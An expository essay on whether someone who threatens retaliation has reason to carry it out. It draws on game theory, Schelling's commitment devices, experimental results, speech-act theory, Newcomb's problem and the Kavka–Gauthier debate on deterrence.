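# Threatened retaliation and stated intentions under timeless decision theory

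## Threats, credibility and commitment

A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm the hearer if the hearer does, or fails to do, a specified thing. Many threats are answers to questions. One person asks, "What would you do if I did that to you?", the other replies, "I would retaliate", and the first does it anyway. The person who made the threat now has to decide whether to retaliate. Retaliation usually requires some sacrifice, and the harm it was meant to prevent has already happened. Does the earlier answer settle the decision?

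The usual view in game theory and decision theory is that a threat to retaliate changes nothing by itself, so a wronged person who made one should take the best option still open. Some decision theorists disagree. Under timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, and the theories that followed it, an agent should, roughly, act as it would have wanted to be committed to act. A follower of one of these theories might therefore seem bound to carry out the threat.

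### The share-or-grab game

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), a draft paper on threats and costly punishment, uses a simple two-player game. Player 1 moves first and either shares a sum of money or grabs most of it. If he shares, the game ends. If he grabs, player 2 either accepts what is left or punishes him, which leaves both with nothing.

| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
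|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shares | 7 | 13 |
| Player 1 grabs, player 2 accepts | 17 | 3 |
| Player 1 grabs, player 2 punishes | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 wants to prevent the grab, and the obvious way is to say, "If you grab, I will punish you." Whether this should worry player 1 depends on what she would do after a grab, so the standard method, backward induction, starts there. She would get 3 by accepting and 0 by punishing. If she cares only about these payoffs, she accepts. Player 1 can work this out before he moves. He expects 7 from sharing and 17 from grabbing, so he grabs.

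Suppose player 2 plans to punish any grab and player 1, expecting this, shares. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing plans alone: player 1 would drop from 7 to 0, and player 2 already gets 13 without having to carry out her threat. This equilibrium survives only because player 1 never tests the threat. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) uses the standard term, non-credible threat, for threatened behaviour that would go against the threatener's own objectives. The usual way to exclude such threats is to require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the plans must still make sense from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Backward induction finds these equilibria, as *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) explains using an attacker who threatens an operation that would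 not be worth carrying out. The share-or-grab game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which player 1 grabs and player 2 accepts.

Her announcement does not disturb this result. It is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and nothing to go back on, and after a grab she still faces 3 or 0. A credible threat is one that the hearer has good reason to expect the speaker will carry out, and so far player 1 has no such reason. (He would not need certainty. Any chance of punishment above 10 in 17 makes sharing the better bet.)

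The assumption that player 2 cares only about these payoffs is important. If she enjoys revenge, or will meet player 1 again next week and wants a reputation, her payoffs are different and punishing may be her best option. The puzzle arises only when retaliating would leave her worse off once the time for it comes.

### Gaining by giving up options

Deterrence means preventing an act by leading the other party to expect that it would leave them worse off. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book of essays on bargaining and nuclear strategy, Schelling (1960) distinguishes warnings from threats. He suggests the word "warning" for cases where the speaker says she will do what she would want to do anyway, such as calling the police on a trespasser. He keeps "threat" for cases where the speaker would clearly prefer not to follow through. Such a threat succeeds only if it deters the act and so never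 has to be carried out, and it fails if the hearer suspects that the speaker would not carry it out.

Schelling answered that the speaker has to change her own situation. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, the seller knows this, and the buyer wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can declare that he will go no higher, but the declaration alone is unconvincing. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. His declaration is now true, and the seller can only accept the offer or refuse it.

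The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a later act more certain than the agent's preferences alone would make it. In the share-or-grab game, player 2 can do the same by signing a contract with an outsider before player 1 moves. Under the contract, she owes the outsider 5 if player 1 grabs and she accepts. Accepting is then worth 3 minus 5, or −2, while punishing is still worth 0, so she would punish. Player 1 sees this and shares, because sharing is worth 7 and a punished grab is worth 0. Player 2 gets 13 and never has to pay the 5.

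A forfeit of 2 would be too small to stop her from accepting, because accepting would still be worth 1. Player 1 would therefore still grab, and she would finish with 1 instead of 3. Schelling notes that a penalty too small to change the later choice is just a loss the player inflicts on herself.

He also saw that player 1 could undermine such a contract by bribing the outsider. If player 1 grabs, player 2 is set to punish him and the outsider to collect nothing, so the outsider would accept a small payment to cancel the contract. Player 1, with 17 at stake, would gladly pay it. The contract deters player 1 only if he cannot reach the outsider, or if the outsider's reputation for never renegotiating is worth more than the bribe.

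Another way to make a threat credible is to hand the decision to somebody else. Schelling describes an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the further consequences. His example is a car insurer, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver it insures because it has future claims to consider. Suppose player 2 in the share-or-grab game hires an agent to move in her place and pays him only if he punishes grabs. The agent will punish a grab even though player 2 prefers 3 to 0, so player 1 again faces 7 or 0. The bet left player 2 both options but made one of them worse for her, whereas hiring the agent removes her choice. But if she can dismiss him after a grab, she will do so to get the 3, and player 1 can foresee this.

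Player 2 ends up with 3 if she has the option of accepting and 13 if she doesn't. Removing an option can never improve the best result available in a private choice that nobody else responds to. She gains here only because player 1 behaves differently once the option is gone. The commitment must therefore exist before he moves, and he must know about it, which is what people mean by precommitment. A secret contract is useless to her, and one signed after the grab can only harm her.

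Player 1 has defences too. He can grab before she signs anything, or make himself impossible to reach so that he never learns of her commitment. He can also bind himself first to grabbing, in which case her threat can no longer deter him and only guarantees that both get nothing. Schelling treats these as moves of the same kind as the threat, and he points out that if both sides bind themselves at once, both lose. Player 2 takes another risk even if her commitment succeeds. If player 1 grabs by mistake, or because he did not believe her, she has to carry out a threat she would rather not carry out. Both players would then like to undo the commitment, since she would get 3 and he would get 17 instead of nothing.

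### How threats work on people

Schelling warned that talk is no substitute for moves, because talking can require less sacrifice than moving. Talk still changed how people played in a laboratory experiment. Dufwenberg and colleagues had 294 participants play versions of the game for money over 20 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time. In half of the sessions, player 2 could send a short free-form message. In the version with the payoffs above, player 1 shared 35% of the time without messages and 63% of the time with them. Player 2 punished 38% of grabs in that version even without messages, so many participants did not care only about the money.

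Across the five payoff versions of the two-step game, player 1 shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When he grabbed instead, player 2 punished 43% of the time if she had threatened to and 18% if she had not. Some of that gap probably reflects who chose to threaten rather than an effect of threatening, since participants who described themselves as more willing to punish unfair offers also sent more threats. Over the whole experiment, player 2 punished about 30% of the time whether or not messages were possible, although those figures cover only the rounds in which player 1 grabbed.

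The paper's own explanation is anger, and it shows how a mere statement could become credible without any contract. In the model player 2 cares about her money but also, when frustrated, about hurting player 1. Her payoff is

own money − θ × frustration × player 1's money,

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes her want to hurt him, and frustration is the gap between what she expected and the best she can still get. Suppose she expected player 1 to share. She was counting on 13, the best she can now get is 3, and her frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, and punishing is worth 0. She punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, which is about 0.018. If she had expected the grab all along, her frustration would be zero and she would accept whatever her temper.

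A threat matters in this model because it changes expectations. If player 2 makes a threat and thinks player 1 believes it, she expects him to share, and if he doesn't, her disappointment makes her want to punish him. The threat is credible because making it changes what she will want. Someone who was wronged but stayed calm may still wonder whether her earlier words oblige her to retaliate. The model gives her no reason to, because it only makes a claim about motives.

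### Causal decision theory and predictors

On causal decision theory, the most widely discussed account of rational choice, that calm person should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. After the grab, nothing player 2 does can undo it. She gets 3 if she accepts and 0 if she punishes, so she should accept, as assumed in the backward induction. Causal decision theorists can still endorse commitment devices. Signing the bet before player 1 moves causes him to share, which brings her 13 instead of 3, so she should be willing to pay up to 10 for a device that is sure to work. But she cannot get the same benefit for free simply by being the sort of person who would punish, because on this theory she should accept once player 1 has grabbed.

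Player 1's response to her contract is ordinary cause and effect. The situation is different if he can respond to her future choice without seeing a contract. The standard example comes from *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969), which took up a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. In the puzzle, a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. In Nozick's version, the agent has seen enough of the predictor's record to believe that its forecast is almost certainly right.

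*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes an agent facing two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box or left it empty, the agent's choice cannot change that, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one. Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take both boxes average $11,000, while those who take only the opaque box average $990,000. A follower of timeless decision theory takes only the opaque box because, as the Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem* explains, both the prediction and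 the choice depend on the output of the agent's decision algorithm.

If player 1 is a predictor, he forecasts how player 2 would respond to a grab, then shares if he expects punishment and grabs if he expects acceptance. Suppose two different people in player 2's position each tell him, "I would retaliate." The first would, but the second would think it over after the grab and accept the 3. A reliable predictor shares with the first, who gets 13, and grabs from the second, who gets 3, although both said the same thing. He may use their statements as evidence, but his choice depends on how he predicts they would respond to a grab.

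Real opponents fall somewhere between this predictor and a listener who believes everything. In the two-step games, Dufwenberg and colleagues asked player 1 how likely punishment was and player 2 how likely she was to punish. Without messages, the average answers nearly matched, at 41% and 38%. With messages, player 1's estimate rose to 60%, while player 2's rose only to 45%. Tough talk therefore gave people some deterrence that they did not intend to back up. It would not work on a predictor, which only a real disposition to punish would deter.

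In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without knowing what is in the opaque box, whereas player 2 chooses after seeing player 1 grab. This difference matters a good deal for retaliation. Either he predicted that she would accept, or he predicted punishment and grabbed by mistake. In both cases the 13 is already gone, and punishing him would lose her the remaining 3.

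## What a speaker takes on by saying "I would retaliate"

Any reason player 2 has to punish a grab must come from something other than the money. The most obvious possible reason is that she said she would, but how much this matters depends on what kind of speech act her statement was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. "I would retaliate" is at least as ambiguous. It can be a prediction, an expression of intention, a promise, a threat or a bluff, and accepting the 3 afterwards means something different in each case.

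### Five readings of one sentence

Read as a prediction, "I would retaliate" is the speaker's forecast of her own behavior, based on evidence such as how she reacted last time. If player 1 grabs and she accepts, the forecast was wrong, and if she never believed it, it was insincere. In neither case has she broken a commitment. The forecast also gives her no reason to retaliate, just as someone who says "I'd lose my temper" has no reason to lose it for the sake of accuracy.

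Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) separates predictions from expressions of intention by the support a speaker could offer for them. Someone who says he is going to fail an exam may be estimating his chances, and then he would point to how little he knows. He may also mean that he plans to fail, and then he would give his reasons for wanting to. Anscombe also imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective records what he buys. If the record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the list doesn't match, the man bought the wrong things. A forecast is like the record and a stated intention is like the list. So if player 2 meant to punish and then accepts, her statement was still true when she made it, and she either failed to do what she intended or changed her mind.

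An intention does constrain player 2 before the time comes to act on it. Klass (2009), in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, sets out Michael Bratman's theory that intentions are partial plans. A person who intends to do something must eventually settle on the means, and must not plan other things that she believes would conflict with it. Klass's example is Jones, a café owner who intends to expand into the building next door. She must eventually find a builder, and she cannot also plan to leave the café's layout unchanged. Her intention narrows the options she considers, rather than adding one more reason to weigh against the costs of expanding. Similarly, if player 2 intends to punish a grab, she should find out how to do it and should not make plans for the 3. She can still reconsider if something relevant changes, and nobody else has a complaint if she does.

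A promise goes further, because its purpose, in Searle's standard classification of speech acts, is to undertake an obligation. *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens 2016) gives a similar account, in which a promisor communicates an intention to take on an obligation by that very act. A promisor who fails to perform has therefore broken an obligation, however sincere she was. A teaching page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University lists Searle's other conditions, including that the speaker believes the act is good for the hearer, and notes that "I promise I will hit you" seems more like a threat. That condition may be too strict, since people do promise things that the hearer turns out not to want. Still, "I would retaliate" is hardly ever a promise to the person who would suffer the retaliation, though it may be a promise to somebody else, such as a business partner who shares player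 2's winnings.

A threat is meant to influence the hearer's decision. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, models it as a move that tries to get the hearer to accept that the game has changed, so that an option he likes now carries a risk of retaliation. For example, Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him if he takes the last slice of pizza. A torturer who tells a prisoner what is about to happen is announcing a plan, but a school bully who wants a sandwich can use the same words as a threat. Schiller distinguishes the two by whether the context gives the hearer a way to avoid the harm. "I would retaliate" doesn't state a way to avoid it, but when the speaker is answering "What would you do if I did that to you?", the question has already identified the act the hearer could refrain from.

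A bluff is a threat from someone who does not intend to carry it out. If player 1 grabs and the bluffer accepts, she is doing what she planned, and she would be changing her mind only if she punished him.

| "I would retaliate" as | Insincere if | If player 1 grabs and she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | she does not expect to punish | her forecast was wrong |
| Expression of intention | she has not settled on punishing | she changed her mind or failed to act |
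| Promise | she does not mean to perform | she broke it, unless the promisee released her |
| Threat | she does not mean to carry it out | she left it unfulfilled |
| Bluff | always | she kept to her plan |

The readings overlap. A sincere threat expresses an intention, and it also gives the hearer some basis for a prediction.

### Whether a threat creates a duty

A promise gives the other person a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that the promisee gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor does in that one matter. If Ann promises Ben a lift home, Ben can require her to drive him or release her from the promise.

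If a threat worked in the same way, player 1 would hold a claim to be punished, which he could waive. After grabbing, he would waive it at once, so such a duty could never make anyone carry out a threat, except perhaps against a wrongdoer who wants the punishment. Player 1 also has no complaint if player 2 drops the threat, since he ends up with 17 instead of nothing.

A speaker who says "If you grab, I will punish you" normally also implies that he will leave the hearer alone otherwise. The hearer could therefore complain if he didn't grab and was punished anyway. Similarly, a mugger who takes the money and then shoots has also gone back on his word. If a threat puts the speaker under any obligation to the hearer, it is an obligation to hold back when the hearer complies.

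*Promises, threats, and the foundations of speech act theory* argues that promises and threats are similar speech acts, and rejects the supposedly fundamental differences between them, including the difference in obligations. A page on threats from Indiana University takes the more familiar view that promises commit the speaker, while threats act as directives to the hearer. The point about waiving favours the familiar view as far as obligations to the hearer are concerned, so anyone who thinks that threats create obligations needs to identify someone else to whom they could be owed.

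*Just threats* (2009) applies John Rawls's account of promising to threats. Rawls held that a social practice creates obligations if it is just and the person has either benefited from it or entered it voluntarily. The article argues that the practice of making threats passes the same tests. It holds that threats help people cooperate, and that weaker parties in particular gain from being able to set limits and back them with credible threats. If Rawls is right about promises, people are also obliged to carry out their threats, except immoral ones, which do not bind, just as immoral promises do not. The article calls this conclusion counterintuitive and says we must either accept it or reject Rawls's account.

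Rejecting the account looks easier. On Hart's view, the obligation to keep a promise comes from the authority the promisee gains, and nothing similar follows for threats. Even on Rawls's view, the people with an interest in player 2's threat would be all those who rely on threats being believed, and each of them is only very slightly worse off when somebody backs down. It is hard to see how such a small, widely spread harm could outweigh the harm of retaliation, which falls on one particular person.

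A particular third party may have a stronger claim. Suppose player 2 tells a neighbour that she would retaliate against anyone who robbed either of them, and he cancels his insurance because of it. If a thief then robs him and she does nothing, he has a real grievance. But the grievance comes from the assurance she gave him, and he could release her from that assurance. She could perhaps also settle the grievance by paying for what he lost, without harming the thief.

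Truthfulness does not require her to retaliate either. If she meant what she said, changing her mind later does not make it a lie. If she was bluffing, she misled player 1 when she spoke, and retaliating afterwards would not undo that.

Some philosophers think this kind of deception has a deeper fault. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman 2010) examines David Velleman's argument about a player who offers to cooperate while planning to cheat. Player 2's bluff has the same structure. When she imagines how her plan looks to player 1, she has to imagine him seeing through it, which makes bluffing pointless. But if he expects her to give up the bluff, it might work after all, and the reasoning repeats without end. Velleman concludes that she has a reason to represent her plans honestly. Hinchman replies that she does not need to see the plan through player 1's eyes, because she could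 explain it to a real or imaginary accomplice who would understand it. That seems right, and in any case Velleman's argument is only a reason not to bluff and does not give someone who has already bluffed a reason to carry out her threat.

A speaker who says "I would retaliate" may have made a commitment to herself. Hinchman distinguishes commitments to other people, such as promises and pledges, from commitments to oneself, such as intentions and resolutions. Commitments to others can be insincere, since a speaker can convince a whole room that she will retaliate without having decided to do it. If she has decided, she has some reason to follow through, because someone who drops every resolution soon cannot rely on her own plans. On Hinchman's account, she makes this kind of commitment with a later self in mind, who will look back on both the decision and the act. Player 2's later self may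 be glad that she took the 3, or may think less of her for it. Either way, she owes the commitment to herself, so she can release herself from it.

Pressure further weakens the case for a duty. Chwang argues that coerced promises create no additional moral reason to keep them. He also argues that they typically don't help predict what the promisor will do, because they don't reliably indicate any intention the promisor didn't already have. A pointed question is not coercion, but someone who says "I would retaliate" because she feels pressured is in a milder version of the same position, and her answer is probably a worse guide to her plans than a statement she volunteered.

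### Conditions that nobody states

Even a sincere intention has conditions. Klass points out that someone who says he intends to go to a faculty meeting does not mean that he will go if it is cancelled. *Insincere Promises*, an earlier book by Ian Ayres and Klass, explains that every stated intention includes an implicit "other things being equal", and that speaker and hearer share a rough understanding of what that covers. A speaker who does not mention a condition outside that understanding misleads the hearer.

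Klass illustrates this with an Alabama case, *Hillcrest Center v. Rone*. The owner of a commercial building told a tenant that she intended to buy the lot next door to provide parking. Trial evidence suggested that she never meant to buy it unless she found a tenant for a new building there. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld the jury's finding of fraud. Nobody would have expected her to buy the lot if a flood destroyed it, but she had never told the tenant that the purchase depended on finding another tenant.

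US law treats threats differently from promises. Someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it can owe punitive damages on top of compensation, and in some cases faces criminal penalties. With threats, the offence is making the threat. Schiller cites Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Virginia v. Black*, which defines a "true threat" as a statement by which the speaker means to communicate a serious intent to commit unlawful violence. The speaker does not have to intend to carry out the threat.

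Klass's later article also distinguishes two kinds of condition by how the speaker plans around them. She takes the outcome of a background condition for granted and treats a foreground condition as an open question. Jones intends to buy the building next door only if she gets a construction loan, and she plans for both outcomes, so the loan is a foreground condition. She would also reconsider if a Starbucks opened across the street, but she plans as if that will not happen, so it is a background condition. People would say she changed her mind if she pulled out because of the Starbucks, but not if she didn't buy because the loan fell through. The distinction depends on how she plans, not on whether she has thought of the possibility. Jones might realise that she would drop the purchase if someone offered her a million dollars to open a skydiving school, and still go on planning as before.

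"I would retaliate" has background conditions too. Most hearers would understand that it does not cover an accidental grab, a grab that player 1 reverses a minute later, or a case in which punishing would now hurt the speaker far more than either player expected. A speaker who holds back for one of those reasons has changed her plan but has not misled anybody.

The ordinary cost of punishing is different, because both players knew from the start that punishing would cost player 2 her 3. In Schelling's sense, a threat is something the speaker would prefer not to carry out, so "I would punish you, unless I'd rather not when the time comes" is not a threat. If player 2 accepts and explains that punishing would have been expensive, she cannot claim that this was an unstated condition player 1 should have understood. Either she changed her mind, she was bluffing, or she had left the question open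 all along and never had the intention she expressed.

Klass's account also suggests that a player 1 who is unsure whether player 2 means her threat could check whether she has prepared to carry it out. People who treat a condition as open tend to put off steps that would be useful only if it were met, as Jones might put off hiring a builder.

### When words change what the speaker will do

A threat that creates no duty may still change what happens after a grab, but only if it changes what player 2 stands to get or what she will want.

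Schiller describes two ways a threat can be credible. The hearer may think the speaker would like to carry it out, perhaps because she is cruel or cannot control her temper. She may only need to seem that way. Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to stop the war, and he called this the "Madman Theory". A threat can also be credible when disputes repeat. Wedge gains nothing from punching Biggs over one slice of pizza, but if she expects many more such disputes, a reputation for punching people may eventually be worth having.

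The share-or-grab game shows how much reputation must affect later opponents for punishment to be worthwhile. Punishing lowers player 2's total payoff by 3 once, and each later opponent who shares instead of grabbing raises it by 10, from 3 to 13. With one more game to play, punishing now increases her expected total if it raises the chance of sharing in that game by more than 30 percentage points. With ten more, an increase of just over 3 points in each is enough. This assumes that later opponents treat past punishment as evidence. Strict backward induction over a known number of rounds rules that out, because she would accept a grab in the last round, so punishing in the round before would not deter the last opponent, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

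She could build this reputation silently, but making a threat first also puts at risk her reputation for meaning what she says. Call her loss from backing down *k*. Accepting is now worth 3 − *k*, and she will punish if *k* is more than 3. The threat works like a contract with a forfeit, except that other people's opinion of her sets the amount. *k* may be large if she makes the threat in front of colleagues she will see for years. If she makes it to a stranger on a train, *k* is close to zero and the threat is cheap talk.

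Reputation is unlikely to explain much of Dufwenberg and colleagues' experimental results. They matched participants with strangers and did not let them identify themselves in their messages, so backing down could not hurt player 2's reputation with her next opponent. They attribute the results to frustration instead. If player 2's temper is strong enough, their model has two equilibria. In one, both players expect sharing and she would punish a grab. In the other, both expect a grab and she accepts it. They prove that a threat can select between the two, so that both players expect sharing after a threat and a grab after silence. Player 2 then gains 10 by making the threat, although it doesn't change the monetary payoffs for any outcome.

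This works only if she expects player 1 to believe her. Suppose she plans to punish a grab but thinks he is only 50% likely to share, so she expects 6.5 on average. After a grab she could still get 3, so her frustration in the model is 3.5 instead of 10. She will punish only if θ, the strength of her temper, is above 3/(3.5 × 17), or about 0.05, which is nearly three times the 0.018 that was enough when she was sure he would share. If she puts the chance of sharing below 3 in 13, or about 23%, a grab does not frustrate her at all. A speaker who doubts that her threat will work is therefore less likely to carry it out.

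The experiment gives this account some support. The more player 2 had expected sharing, the more likely she was to punish a grab, even after the researchers accounted for whether she had made a threat. That expectation should not matter to someone who cares only about money or a fair division. Participants who rated their anger above 5 out of 10 punished more often than the rest, and those who mostly sent threats reported slightly more anger at a grab. In a regression that accounted for differences between participants, the odds of punishment were still about 3.4 times higher after a threat.

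This evidence doesn't show whether the threat or the decision to punish came first. When the researchers added player 2's own stated plan to the regression, her threat and her expectation no longer helped to predict what she did. That result is consistent with threats working by changing plans, but equally consistent with people deciding to punish and then saying so.

A longer version of the game comes closer to a threat made under provocation. Player 1 had to grab twice before player 2 could respond, and she could send a message only after his first grab. He backed off 55% of the time if she sent a threat and 34% if she sent anything else. When he grabbed again, she punished him 43% of the time after a threat and 23% after another message.

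### How much "probably" is worth

Now suppose that player 2 says, "I would probably retaliate." If *p* is the chance that she punishes, a grab is worth 17 × (1 − *p*) to player 1 on average, and sharing is worth 7. He does better by sharing if

17 × (1 − *p*) < 7, which means *p* > 10/17, or about 59%.

This assumes that he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average.

In its plainest sense, "probably" means more likely than not, so it covers any chance of retaliation above 50%. At 55%, grabbing is worth 7.65 to Player 1 and he grabs, but at 60% it is worth 6.80 and he shares. Player 2 could correctly say "probably" in both cases, so he could not tell from the word which case he was in. She may mean 80%, and if he knows that, the hedge does her no harm.

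He also has to allow for bluffing. Suppose he takes "probably" to mean 70% but suspects that one in five people who talk like this is bluffing and will never punish. He then puts the chance of punishment at 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and grabs. If she had left out the hedge and he had taken a sincere "I would" as certain, the same suspicion would have left his estimate at 80%, and he would have shared. But if he dismisses flat threats as bluster and thinks that someone who says "probably" has considered the matter honestly, the hedged statement may deter him more.

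A cautious player 1 is easier to deter. If he values money in proportion to its square root, 17 is worth only about 1.6 times as much to him as 7. Any chance of punishment above 36% then makes him share, so even the weakest sense of "probably" deters him if he believes it.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. Dufwenberg and colleagues always let player 1 gain 10 from a successful grab but varied the amounts. The table compares the chance of punishment that would deter a risk-neutral player 1 with how often player 2 actually punished a grab in the two-step games.

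| Player 1 gets by sharing / by a successful grab | Cost to player 2 of punishing | Chance needed to deter | Punished, no messages | Punished, messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 19 | 1 | 53% | 65% | 50% |
| 8 / 18 | 2 | 56% | 48% | 50% |
| 7 / 17 | 3 | 59% | 38% | 31% |
| 6 / 16 | 4 | 63% | 23% | 24% |
| 5 / 15 | 5 | 67% | 8% | 20% |

Player 2 punished often enough to make sharing the better choice for player 1 only when punishing cost her just 1 and she could not send messages. These rates come only from rounds in which player 1 grabbed, and he may have grabbed mostly from opponents who sounded unlikely to punish. But player 2's own estimates of the chance of punishment, collected in every round, averaged 45% when she could send messages, below every threshold in the table. Player 1's average estimate of 60% was close to the average threshold, so a hedge that lowered it by a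 few points might have led some participants to grab.

Saying "probably" also doesn't tell player 1 why player 2 is unsure. Player 2 may be predicting her own temper. She may have decided to punish only if a friend is around to help. Then a player 1 who knows the friend is abroad can ignore the threat, and one who knows the friend is at home should treat it as certain. Or she may not have made up her mind.

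Adding "probably" also changes what the speaker takes on. Someone who says "I'll probably give you a lift" breaks no promise if he doesn't turn up. Likewise, "I would probably retaliate" sounds more like a forecast or an unfinished decision than a settled intention. Accepting one grab wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong, since someone who retaliates against 60% of grabs accepts the other 40%.

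Hedged threats are also easier to disown. In one of Schiller's examples, two friends disagree about which film to see, and one says, "Well, maybe I'll just go home..." If the other accuses him of being childish, he can say that he has responsibilities at home. He could not say that if he had openly threatened to leave over the choice of film. A hedge therefore lowers *k*, the cost of backing down, and a player 1 who notices this has reason to think punishment less likely than the word "probably" alone suggests.

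## Whether intending to retaliate makes retaliation rational

Suppose player 2 fully intended to punish a grab and told player 1 so before he moved, but he grabbed anyway. She would still lose the remaining 3 by punishing him. Some philosophers have argued that she should punish him regardless, because it was rational for her to form the intention, and a rational intention makes the intended act rational. The argument comes from a debate over nuclear deterrence, where retaliation would be as pointless as in the share-or-grab game but would do far more harm.

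### Good reasons to intend and none to act

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack by its rival. The nation is confident the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate, and fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

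Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. She probably has to intend to harm innocent people if she is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. That intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The harm she threatens is very large, but roughly equal to the harm of the offence or smaller.
4. If the offence happened anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

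He concludes that it would be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. People usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, because most intentions affect the world only through that act. A deterrent intention also affects what the rival does, and if it succeeds, the agent never has to act on it.

A good and rational agent may be unable to form the intention to retaliate. On Kavka's account, a morally good agent treats conclusive moral reasons as settling what to do, and a rational agent's intentions follow her view of the reasons. So an agent who is both cannot intend to do what she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to do. She can pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counts that only as trying to form the intention.

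The same difficulty arises without the moral reasons. Suppose player 1 can tell what player 2 intends, and is 90% likely to share if she really intends to punish him for grabbing. With that intention, her average payoff is 0.9 × 13, or 11.7. Without it, he grabs and she gets 3. But she knows in advance that if he does grab, she would do better to accept than to punish him.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) reduces the problem to a single person with nobody to threaten. A billionaire shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. Any payment will reach her account hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she is free to change her mind once she has the money.

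She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but she can see that by tomorrow afternoon drinking the toxin will gain her nothing, so she expects not to drink it. If at midnight she plans to change her mind in the morning, she does not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect no such intention. The contract also forbids her to commit herself by signing a penalty agreement, hiring a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink, or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

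Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. People can't form an intention just because they would be paid for having it, just as they can't form a belief for that reason. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the player's best course and concluded that the model was useless to a rational player, because the course it identified as best was irrational.

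### From a rational intention to a rational act

David Gauthier thought that a rational agent could form the deterrent intention, and that she should then carry it out. He argued for this in a 1984 article, "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality". Going by the account that MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, gives of it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to do whatever maximizes expected utility, meaning whatever has the best average result by the agent's own preferences, with each result weighted by its probability.
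2. In a deterrent situation, forming the intention to retaliate maximizes expected utility.
3. So it is rational to form the intention.
4. It is rational to intend an act only if it would be rational to carry it out.
5. So it is rational to retaliate, provided that nothing has changed except that the threat has failed, which the agent allowed for when she formed the intention.

In the share-or-grab game, intending to retaliate gives player 2 a better average result whenever it makes player 1 more than 3/13 (about 23%) likely to share, so it is clearly worthwhile at 90%. If he grabs, then under the 1984 theory she should punish him and take 0, as long as she still thinks her estimate of the odds was right. This is close to the advice to act as one would have wanted to be committed to act. However, Gauthier's argument relies on an intention that other people can detect, while timeless decision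 theory relies on predictions of the choice itself.

Kavka accepts step 4 too, but reasons in the opposite direction, from the claim that retaliation would be irrational to the conclusion that nobody can rationally intend it. Step 4 therefore can't settle whether he or Gauthier is right. MacIntosh points out that Gauthier's version sounds like wishful thinking, since it moves from "it would help her if punishing were rational" to "punishing is rational". Gauthier's defence is that rationality, unlike truth, is not an independent fact. An agent who adopts the most useful disposition and then acts on it will do better than one who picks the most useful act every time, because other people respond to her disposition. On his view, her way of choosing is therefore the rational one.

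Brams and Kilgour, who also worked on deterrence theory, thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a precommitment guaranteed that the retaliator would carry out the threat. Player 2 has no such guarantee, since she can reconsider after a grab. The philosopher Mark Vorobej built an objection on this, using Gauthier's own principles. Punishing grabs is player 2's most useful disposition before player 1 moves, but accepting them becomes the most useful once he has grabbed. If she should act on whichever disposition is most useful, she should switch and take the 3. She can foresee the switch, so by step 4 she cannot rationally intend to punish in the first place.

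Gauthier had anticipated this, and said that she took the chance of failure into account when she formed the intention, so reconsidering afterwards would count it twice. MacIntosh replies that her situation has changed. When she formed the intention, it might have led either to sharing or to a punishment that would harm her too, but now sharing is impossible and retaliating would only do harm. Gauthier can add that nobody would fear a person who reconsiders. Before the grab, that is a reason to be someone who doesn't reconsider, but it no longer applies once the grab has happened.

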